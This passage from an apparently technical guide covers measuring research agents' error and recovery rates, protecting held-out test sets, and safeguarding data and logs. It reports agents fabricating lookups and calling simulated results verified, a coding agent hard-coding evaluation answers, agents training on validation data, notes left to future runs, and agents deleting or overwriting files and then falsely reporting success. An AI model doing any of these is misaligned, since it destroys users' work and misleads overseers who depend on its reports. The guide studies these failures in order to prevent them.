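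Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent attempts the project 60 times, with 100 steps per attempt. Eight runs contain no error, and the other 52 contain at least one. Across all 60 runs, the agent takes a total of 2,600 steps before its first error or a clean finish. It repairs 30 of the 52 first errors by itself. Informed restarts rescue another 16 runs, and restarts from after the error fail to rescue the remaining six.

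| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, q | 52 / 2,600 | 2.0% | 1.5–2.6% |
| Irreversible share, u | 6 / 52 | 12% | 5–23% |
| Repair rate, R | 30 / (30 + 16) | 65% | 51–77% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts. The limit on the success rate depends only on the product qu, estimated directly from the counts as six irreversible errors in 2,600 steps. Over 100 steps the limit is 79%, with an interval from 60% to 90%. At its present repair rate, the agent should succeed in about 43% of runs. If far fewer of the 60 runs had succeeded, the agent might be making more errors, or repairing fewer, after its first one. The procedure counts only first errors because the first error may partly cause later ones.

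The interval for u is wide because irreversible errors are rare. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either way would take a sample of roughly 140 errors, and narrowing it to three points would take about 380. Even if the investigator had found no irreversible errors among the 52, u could be as high as 7%.

Restarts also use a lot of compute. Restarting five times from before and five times from after each of the 22 unrepaired errors produces 220 partial projects, which could use up to 220,000 GPU-hours. A miniature version of the project, with training runs of one GPU-hour and a budget of ten, would need at most 2,200. It keeps the same ratio between the budget and the compute needed for a training run, so errors that are irreversible for lack of compute still show up. However, the agent may make different mistakes on a smaller project.

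### Reading the logs of failed runs

When only the logs are available, an annotator can read them and judge what went wrong in each run. Wang and colleagues did this for their 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. All but seven came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that require web searches, files or code. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each log in full and filled in a 38-field form covering where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what might have stopped it.

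In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup that never took place. In 68 runs, the logs contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the results as verified.

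An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or a retry. No response fully removed the faulty state, although four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again.

The study found no successful repairs, but this gives no estimate of R because the study's design excluded them. The form covered only the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fully repaired fault could not qualify. The collection also contained no runs that a repair had saved.

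The study gives no estimate of u either. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but that does not make the other 60 irreversible. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again but someone could still have corrected. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about external damage.

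Wang and colleagues had no human annotations to compare with Claude's, but the Who&When runs came with human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It placed the start earlier than the label in 37 runs, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it, and later in 11. The finding that faults start early is therefore better supported than the finer classifications, which depend on Claude's judgment alone.

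Successful runs are needed to tell whether agents that succeed pay more attention to evidence than agents that fail. The study of coding agents by Zhao and colleagues included 610 successful runs as well as the 1,184 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full logs. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, while they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the main problem is unused evidence.

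In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. If every failed run contained at least one error, about 27% of runs with an error still succeeded. That figure understates R, because the agent can also repair errors in a failed run before making the fatal one. The time for repair was usually short, with a median of one step between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. The gaps might have been longer if the agent had been restarted with a hint.

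Both studies also show why runs that end abnormally need close inspection. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and left out 1,197 that crashed or did not finish, mainly because of infrastructure faults. A run in which an agent wrecked its own environment could fall into that group, and excluding it would make u look too low. In Who&When, the model provider's content filter cut off 26 of one system's 58 runs, and in 25 of them the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Counting those as agent errors would make q look too high.

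### Counting errors and repairs

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured recovery from an agent's own errors more directly. It tested the small model Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks in which an agent uses software tools over many turns. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked the errors and repairs. The agent made an error at 19.5% of its steps and later recovered from 18.7% of those errors. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any, but in only 3.4% of such runs on the benchmark based on customer-service conversations.

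Calculating q directly from these rates would make the formula for success predict too many failures. By Li and Cai's figures, the model either made no errors or corrected them all in about 28% of runs. Yet it completed about 40% of the tasks, so some of the errors that the judge counted must have been harmless, or not errors at all.

Li and Cai then trained the model to recover, using restarts much like those in step 5. They saved the environment after each action, returned to a point after a suspected mistake and inserted a hint from a stronger model. The trained model's recovery rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with an ordinary method, and it also made fewer errors. A project that already uses such restarts for training could estimate u from them with little extra work, by recording which errors the agent never repairs even with a hint.

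### Planting errors on purpose

Natural errors are rare and varied, so some researchers introduce errors deliberately. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. It ran each task in pairs from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the agent's action succeeded but the agent never received confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run in a pair succeeded, they completed the run with the fault 46.7% of the time.

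The normal run in each pair, like a restart from just before an error, shows whether the agent can do the task without the error. Without the normal runs, the only figure would be the 39.0% success rate across all runs with a fault, which mixes failures to recover with failures that would have happened anyway.

Whether simple retries work depends heavily on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues also tested two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. When a fault occurred before the action had changed anything, simple retries recovered 78% of the tasks that the models could otherwise do. When the change had gone through but the confirmation was lost, they recovered 21%. In four tasks where a change could stop partway, simple retries never worked.

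An action that cannot be undone does not always lead to an irreversible error. Two of the tasks involved sending messages that the agent could not recall. Every retry sent a second alert in the task that pages an on-call engineer, but retries did no harm in the task that notifies several services. The set-up of the receiving systems can matter more than the agent. When Sah and colleagues made all the receiving systems recognise repeated requests by their labels, the larger models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%. A measured value of u therefore applies to one agent in one set-up, and the project should measure it again after changing either.

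Thousands of runs do not make up for a small number of tasks. In the main experiment, labelling requests raised recovery by 10.7 percentage points over simple retries, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 24 points because the 5,760 runs covered only 12 tasks. Likewise, 60 runs of one image-classifier project would be weak evidence about u in other projects.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) split recovery into noticing a fault, changing the plan and finishing the task. Each run had one planted fault, across 24 tasks in simulated services such as file systems and travel bookings. Six models treated the fault as a problem in 91% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of comparable runs where nothing was wrong. Asking two of the models to check every result did not improve detection.

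Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10 points more often. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often, so an investigator who measured only R would miss that reasoning models need help noticing errors and ordinary models need help responding to them.

Kraishan judged recovery by checking whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as a run without one. Two runs without faults agreed only 63% of the time. Wrong values and timeouts made no clear difference to that rate, but losing a tool reduced it to 40%. A single restart from a point before the error is therefore a poor control. Retrained models also differ from one another, so machine learning researchers should check whether each result is valid rather than whether it is identical.

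Neither experiment can estimate u for natural errors. The researchers chose which faults to plant, so the share that turned out to be irreversible depends on their choice. Planting faults is a good way to measure R for each type of error. An investigator can then combine these values with counts of how often each type occurs naturally.

### What success curves can show about recovery

Another possible source of evidence is the curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The evaluation organisation METR publishes such data, measuring a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the curve's shape.

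In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant risk would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failures, but noted that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

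An agent can recover well from errors and still have a constant risk per step. In the formula with q, u and R, the risk for an agent that repairs 90% of its recoverable errors is constant, but lower than that of an agent that repairs fewer. The curve would reveal recovery only if the chance of repair changed during the task.

In 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant risk. Newer analyses had fitted a more flexible curve, known as a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is

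S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

The number s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The risk of failure is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents' risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even when the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per minute and the other half 10%. The average success rate is then 63% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 20-minute tasks and 34% on 40-minute tasks. A single constant risk that gave 63% at 10 minutes would give 39% at 20 minutes and 15% at 40, so the risk across the mixture seems to fall.

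Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks whose risk falls, stays constant or rises, and no amount of extra data on single runs would show which. The fitted k is only a lower bound on the value within tasks, and the same holds for the type of curve that METR uses.

Under certain assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure is constant. Suppose one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z is the task's difficulty, t is its length, s is a fixed time scale, and k describes how the risk changes during the task. Two independent runs then both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the risk is constant (k = 1), two runs of 30-minute tasks both succeed as often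 as one run of 60-minute tasks. If k = 2, the equivalent length is about 42 minutes.

The table shows what this means for an imaginary agent that completes half of 60-minute tasks. Its single-run success curve is the same in all three cases.

| Risk within each task | k | One run of a 30-minute task succeeds | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 64% | 47% |
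| Constant | 1 | 64% | 50% |
| Rising | 2 | 64% | 57% |

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. Ruiqi Zhao applied the method to two releases of the data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the earlier release, the five strongest models all showed evidence of a rising risk. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and none of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on.

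A rising risk could come from errors that build up during a task, or from difficulty for an agent growing faster than the time a person needs. To separate these explanations, Ruiqi Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and planting errors in it. Knowing whether the risk falls, stays constant or rises would still not be enough to estimate the irreversible share, u, because all three patterns are possible with any value of u.

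### Why resets hide irreversible errors

A benchmark that rebuilds the environment before every attempt removes the damage from earlier ones. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks in running computer systems, such as recovering a crashed server. Each agent had three attempts per task, each on a newly built system. This keeps the attempts independent and the comparison between agents fair. But if an agent wipes a disk in its first attempt, it gets a new one for the second, so its best score out of three overstates how well it would do on a project with only one disk.

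The checks in InfraBench show roughly how much a reset can remove. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a system worked again and 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. Most of what they left behind is probably recoverable, but in a project without resets, the next attempt would start with it still in place.

A small change to the design would let researchers measure the damage. After each failed attempt, the agent tries again from both the state it left behind and a fresh copy of the environment, with its context cleared each time. Suppose it succeeds 24% of the time from the state it left behind and 30% of the time from the fresh copy. If irreversible damage is the only difference between the two, it occurs in 1 − 24/30 = 20% of failed attempts. This share is w in the formula for retrying whole attempts.

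What a failed attempt leaves behind can also help the next one. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a survival game in which the world and the agent's character persist. Wasted materials are gone, but an enemy that knocks the character down can remain weakened, which may make the next fight easier. In a research project, a failed attempt can likewise leave useful code or a partly trained model. Comparing used and fresh environments measures the net effect of these losses and gains, so the investigator should also list what each failed attempt destroyed.

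None of the studies discussed here measures u for machine learning research. METR's tasks come closest because they include such research, but Ord notes that, among other differences, they may have looser resource limits than real work. If compute is plentiful, an agent can redo work that a real project would not have the compute to repeat. A laboratory that wants a value for u therefore has to estimate it from its own agents' runs, under its usual budget and backup arrangements.

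## How to protect a held-out test set

Once test scores have influenced the choice of a model, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new data. Every test set is a random sample, so by chance its examples suit some models slightly better than others. Someone who picks a model for its high test score is partly picking it for this luck, which won't carry over to new data.

Evaluating a model on the test set does no harm if no choice depends on the score. The agent in the image-classifier project can test its finished classifier, report the score and stop. It could test that classifier a hundred times, since the same model gets the same score each time. The test set becomes a less reliable measure once a score affects a choice, and the problem grows with the number of different choices the scores could have led to.

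### Picking the best of several fixed models

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy on new images is 90%. On 10,000 test images, its score will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. If the agent tests ten equally good classifiers that make unrelated errors, the best score will average about 90.5%. If it tests 1,000, the best score will average about 91%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee for this situation. It assumes that someone fixed all k models before seeing any test results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, the chance that one model's score on n images differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

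2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within this margin of the true accuracies. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for 1,000 models. It grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm.

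### How coin flips can score 60%

Test scores do far more damage when the agent uses them to build its next model. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on competition leaderboards. To see how a slightly stronger version works, suppose a coin flip decides which of two labels each of the 10,000 test images has, so no model can be right more than half the time on new images.

1. Create 1,000 guessers, each of which assigns a random label to every image.
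2. Get each guesser's test score. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 points.
3. Reverse all the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%. A guesser with 49.3% now has 50.7%.
4. Combine the guessers by taking a majority vote on each image.

A normally distributed score is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations away from its mean. After step 3, all of these differences are in the guessers' favour, so they are right on 50.4% of the test images on average. Each image therefore gets an average of about 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 15.8 votes. The majority is right if more than 500 votes are right. The average is 4 votes, or 0.25 standard deviations, above 500, and the number of correct votes is approximately normally distributed, so the majority is right on about 60% of the test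 images. It would still be right on only 50% of new images.

With k guessers and n images, the vote's accuracy is about Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When k is much smaller than n, the false gain is roughly √(k/n)/π, so quadrupling the number of guessers doubles it. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the guessers that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which gives about 57%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes an attack that weights the votes by the guessers' scores, which would raise the result here to about 62%.

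Only the last of these 1,001 models, the vote, depends on the test scores. The margin for 1,001 fixed models is 2.3 points, but the vote's score is 10 points too high. The guarantee doesn't cover the vote because nobody could have specified it before seeing the scores. For the guarantee to cover it, k has to include every vote the scores could have produced. Each guesser is either reversed or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes, and the margin grows to 18.7 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) count the same way in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything an analyst has learned from the test set fits into b bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵇ different models.

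The table applies this to the agent's 10,000 test images and the ten full training runs that its budget allows.

| What the agent tests | Models that could result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One finished model | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Ten models, all fixed in advance | 10 | 1.7 points |
| Ten models in turn, learning only whether each beats the best so far | 512 | 2.2 points |
| Ten models in turn, seeing every exact score | about 10³⁶ | 6.6 points |
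| A vote of 1,000 random guessers | about 10³⁰¹ | 18.7 points |

These margins allow for the worst case, and most errors are much smaller. But ordinary analysis can also overfit badly, even when it seems careful. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

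### Rationing what the test set reveals

According to Dwork and colleagues, the only known safe way to validate in several rounds had been to collect a fresh holdout set each time. They proposed a reusable holdout that analysts can access only through a program. The program compares each submitted model's training accuracy with its holdout accuracy. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed overfitting budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single record affects the answers much.

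With the random records, this method prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be up to 4 points off. An image classifier often gets nearly all of its training images right, so almost every query would exceed the threshold, which would use up the budget. But the method works with other first estimates, so the agent could submit its validation score instead of its training accuracy.

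The formal guarantee needs far more data than most projects have. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing answers to 100 queries to within 4 points with 95% confidence takes nearly nine million holdout records, even if the overfitting budget is one. Their experiment succeeded with 10,000 records using less cautious settings than the proof requires, so the method can work at that size but isn't guaranteed to.

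Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that reveals a new score only if the model is clearly better than the best one so far. The organiser sets a step, for example one percentage point. If a new model beats the last released score by more than one step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Successive models that score 90.2%, 90.8% and 91.3% would get 90%, 90% and 91%. With one-point steps there can be only about 100 improvements, however many models people submit, and the repeated answers reveal very little.

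Blum and Hardt tried the random-guesser attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the error in the best score among the same number of models fixed in advance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the restriction did competitors little harm, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

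According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder's guarantee also needs a lot of data, about a million examples for an error of one point. The paper shows that the Ladder fails if one participant can open a new account for every submission, because each account starts without a previous best. Several agents working in parallel could cause the same problem, so they should share one Ladder and one query limit. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added random noise to the Ladder's comparisons and answers. This makes the worst-case error shrink faster as the test set's size n grows, in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The noisy version also resists an attack that misleads the original.

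### Why real benchmarks overfit less than the theory allows

Researchers reused public test sets for years without any of these protections. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two 2019 studies of whether this had caused overfitting. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public rankings during more than 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

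One reason is that many benchmarks have more than two categories. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, while the coin-flip attack gains 10 points with the same ratio of queries to images. Researchers' habits may also help, because those who use the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are, as Blum and Hardt point out, in effect following the Ladder.

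Bertran and colleagues examine a third explanation, that successful methods in machine learning have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores but usually keeps only a few familiar choices, such as a type of model, a training method and some settings. If those choices fit into one line of text, they can't contain much information about individual test examples.

### Testing the explanation on research agents

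The human evidence from 2019 may not apply to agents, which can run hundreds of experiments without supervision. Bertran and colleagues therefore tested agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. Five were for classification (census records, simulated gene measurements, the sentiment of sentences and two image collections), and the other three were for generating images, modelling language and predicting which of two answers people prefer. In each of up to several hundred rounds, an explorer agent edited a training program, trained a model and received its validation score. The researchers used a separate holdout set, which no agent could access, to check whether the validation scores were inflated.

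Whenever the explorer's score improved, a second agent summarised the method in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32. A third agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data. With 32 tokens, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 improvements. The three failures were on image classification, where the short summaries left out necessary details. With an empty summary, reproducers only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt.

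For a classifier with 94% accuracy, the 5% tolerance is 4.7 points, so the test could miss an inflation of one or two points, which is often the whole difference between competing models. The formal guarantee for short summaries is also loose. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points. The comparison with the holdout set is more convincing, because the explorers' validation and holdout results stayed close together on all eight datasets.

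In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It performed as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on every dataset. Bertran and colleagues set limits of 50 queries and seven improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the number of answer sequences that can lead to the j-th improvement is at most

C(49, j − 1),

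the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the other 49 queries. This is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. Using this number as k, and dividing the 5% risk equally among the seven improvements, gives margins from 2.4 to 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. The agent in the image-classifier project also has 5,000 validation images, so the same margins would apply to it. A tighter calculation for the five classification tasks, most of which had more validation examples, gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

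Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only goal was to maximise validation performance, and gave them all the validation examples and labels. In several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The explorers had trained their models on the validation data, which is a cruder failure than choosing a model by its validation score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries couldn't match the inflated results, so this check flagged all 38 cases. It also flagged 6 of the other 64 improvements.

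The instructions and the access changed together, so this experiment can't show how often an agent with access but neutral instructions would do the same. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers asked two coding agents to write a program that identifies Quran verses in transcripts of recitations, and gave each agent the evaluation data and a score to improve. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote the answers to particular examples into its program, using 19 to 41 verse numbers per run. Claude Code never did. Codex's error score was about ten times lower as a result.

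In a second round, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated the runs from each other. Codex stopped memorising, and its large lead disappeared. Its method still did better than Claude Code's on the main part of the held-out test, so an agent that cheats on a visible score may also have found a good solution. They made all four changes at once, so it isn't clear which one stopped the memorising.

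Faulty measurement can look like overfitting. Earlier research agents got worse the longer they searched, and researchers blamed overfitting to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested this explanation on 30 past Kaggle competitions. When agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, the system beat about 57% of entries after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. When a separate program scored every model on the same hidden labels, those figures rose to 72% and 76%. Choosing the final model on another unseen set made little further difference. The team concluded that lucky data splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code had caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

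Agents overfit even when they see only scores, if the validation set is very small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on a benchmark of 107 tasks from only 32 of them. It received the average prediction error for six models, while the experimenters kept a seventh model hidden. Over 34 attempts, the error for the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error for the hidden model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The data contained hundreds of task results, but because the goal was to predict a new model's score, the agent had only six examples.

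### When the research software selects on test scores

Hiding the test labels from the agent does not protect the test set if the surrounding software shows the agent test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To check whether the systems trained on test data, the experimenters randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had never seen those labels should score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. Some projects scored higher, but only because of the partial or made-up datasets mentioned earlier. Neither system had used the test data during training.

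Both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to pursue or report. The experimenters took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the order of the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

| Experiment chosen in 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
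|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

This bias comes from the systems' design. In each system, the component that rates finished experiments receives their test results. The developers could remove the bias by giving that component only the validation results. Otherwise, the software could still select a result by its test score even if a laboratory told its agent never to do so.

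Such selection is hard to detect afterwards. In the same study, a language model judged whether projects contained one of four flaws, including selection by test score. Half of the projects had one, in some cases because the experimenters had inserted it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the full records, it flagged 67% of the projects that had selected by test score, but also 27% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had this flaw, only about one in five flagged projects would actually have it. A record of every test-set query would show more reliably whether selection had occurred.

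### Setting up the test set

In the image-classifier project, the test images and labels should be stored on a machine that the agent cannot read. The agent submits a trained model, and a separate program scores it and records the request. The same program can score models on the 5,000 validation images, so that every model is evaluated the same way. Hiding the validation labels prevents the agent from training on them. The agent can see exact validation scores because the validation set is meant for choosing between models.

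Before the first full run, the agent should write down how it will select the final model, for example by the highest validation accuracy. The program then accepts one model for the final test. The project could also divide the 10,000 test images in half and reserve one half in case something goes wrong with the other. This would raise the margin for a single model from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

### What can be recovered after a leak

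Suppose the agent has scored three models on the test images and kept the best. If it finished training all three before it saw any test score, only the choice between them is spoiled. The agent can follow the project's earlier written rule and pick the model with the highest validation accuracy. That model's test score is valid because the test images weren't used to select it. Without such a rule, the agent can still report the best of the three scores with a margin of 1.5 points instead of 1.4, but it must disclose that it chose by test score. Models that the agent trained after seeing the scores need a different test set.

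Fresh test images solve the problem completely if they come from the same source as the old ones. The project may not need many, since about 2,050 images give a margin of 3 points for one model and about 4,600 give 2 points. The main difficulty is matching the original data. Recht and colleagues found accuracy drops that suggest a new test set can be harder than the old one even when its makers follow the same procedure.

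If new images are unavailable, the project can reset the agent to a snapshot from before the leak and repeat the later work. The reset agent must not receive anything that depends on the test scores. Some of the agents that Askarbekuly and colleagues tested wrote notes to "future runs" in a memory that persisted after the session, or read the work of parallel runs through shared version history. A reset therefore has to cover memory files and code branches as well as logs and checkpoints.

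A complete reset between runs makes repeated testing much less harmful. If five runs start from the same clean snapshot and nothing passes between them, none of the resulting models depends on the test set. Reporting the best one is like picking the best of five fixed models, with a margin of 1.6 points. This holds even if a supervisor orders each reset because the last score was disappointing, as long as they set the maximum number of runs in advance and count them all. If the supervisor also rewrites the instructions in response to the scores, information about the test set reaches the later runs.

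Resetting the context also leaves the language model's weights unchanged. If the model learned about a public test set during its original training, every fresh session starts with that knowledge. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge could bypass both of their restrictions and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended. For the same reason, a laboratory that trains its next agent on the logs of earlier runs should first remove the test scores from them.

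A saved copy can restore a file or an agent's context, but it cannot make a researcher forget a test score. Someone who knows that stronger distortion of the training images raised the test score cannot plan the next experiment as if they didn't know. The team can instead hand the remaining choices to a colleague or a fresh agent who has not seen the scores.

Once a project publishes a model chosen partly by its test score, it can't control how others use that choice. Other teams may start from the model, copy its settings and discard the alternatives it beat. Withdrawing the test score later doesn't remove its influence on those teams' models. Even if they never opened the test set themselves, they too need new data for an independent estimate.

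## How to protect data, checkpoints and experiment records

Data, checkpoints and logs are easier to protect than a test set because researchers can copy them. Whether losing them is irreversible depends mostly on where the copies are and who can delete them.

### What each loss costs

The table lists what the image-classifier project would have to do to replace each kind of file.

| Lost file | What replacing it takes | What may still be missing |
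|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as photographs or people's answers | Collecting it again | Anything that happened only once |
| Processed data, such as resized images | Rerunning the code on the raw data | Nothing, if the code, settings and random seed survive |
| Checkpoint | Another training run, here up to 100 GPU-hours | The exact weights |
| Experiment log | Repeating the experiments | Proof of what happened the first time |

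Raw and processed data can be hard to tell apart. If someone removed 300 blurred training images by hand, no program can repeat those decisions, so the list of removed images is raw data even though it came from a cleaning step. The same goes for corrected labels and notes on why the team left out a run.

Logs take up little space, and people tend to undervalue them. If the agent loses the record of its requests to the test-set program, the classifier works as well as before, but the agent can no longer show that it used the test set only once. Repeating the experiments would produce new scores without proving anything about the old ones.

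Overwriting a file can be worse than deleting it because the loss is harder to notice. A program that needs a missing file usually stops with an error, but if a script has saved shrunken images over the originals, every later program finds files with the right names and keeps running. An evaluation script that always writes to the same results file destroys the previous run's results each time, and the agent may discover this only when it needs to compare five runs. By then, an automatic backup may have replaced its good copy with the overwritten file.

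### What agents do to files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run every command without asking. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

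Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved writes, 39% involved deletions and 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords. The writes included replacing program code with placeholders, emptying files and replacing real content with generated data. The last is especially dangerous in research because invented numbers in a results file can look just like measured ones.

Among the reported cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The 40% is not an estimate of the irreversible share, u, because few people publish reports of deletions they quickly reversed.

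In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. That figure is probably too high for file damage in general, because people don't report overwritten files they haven't noticed.

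### Why users could not prevent or reverse the damage

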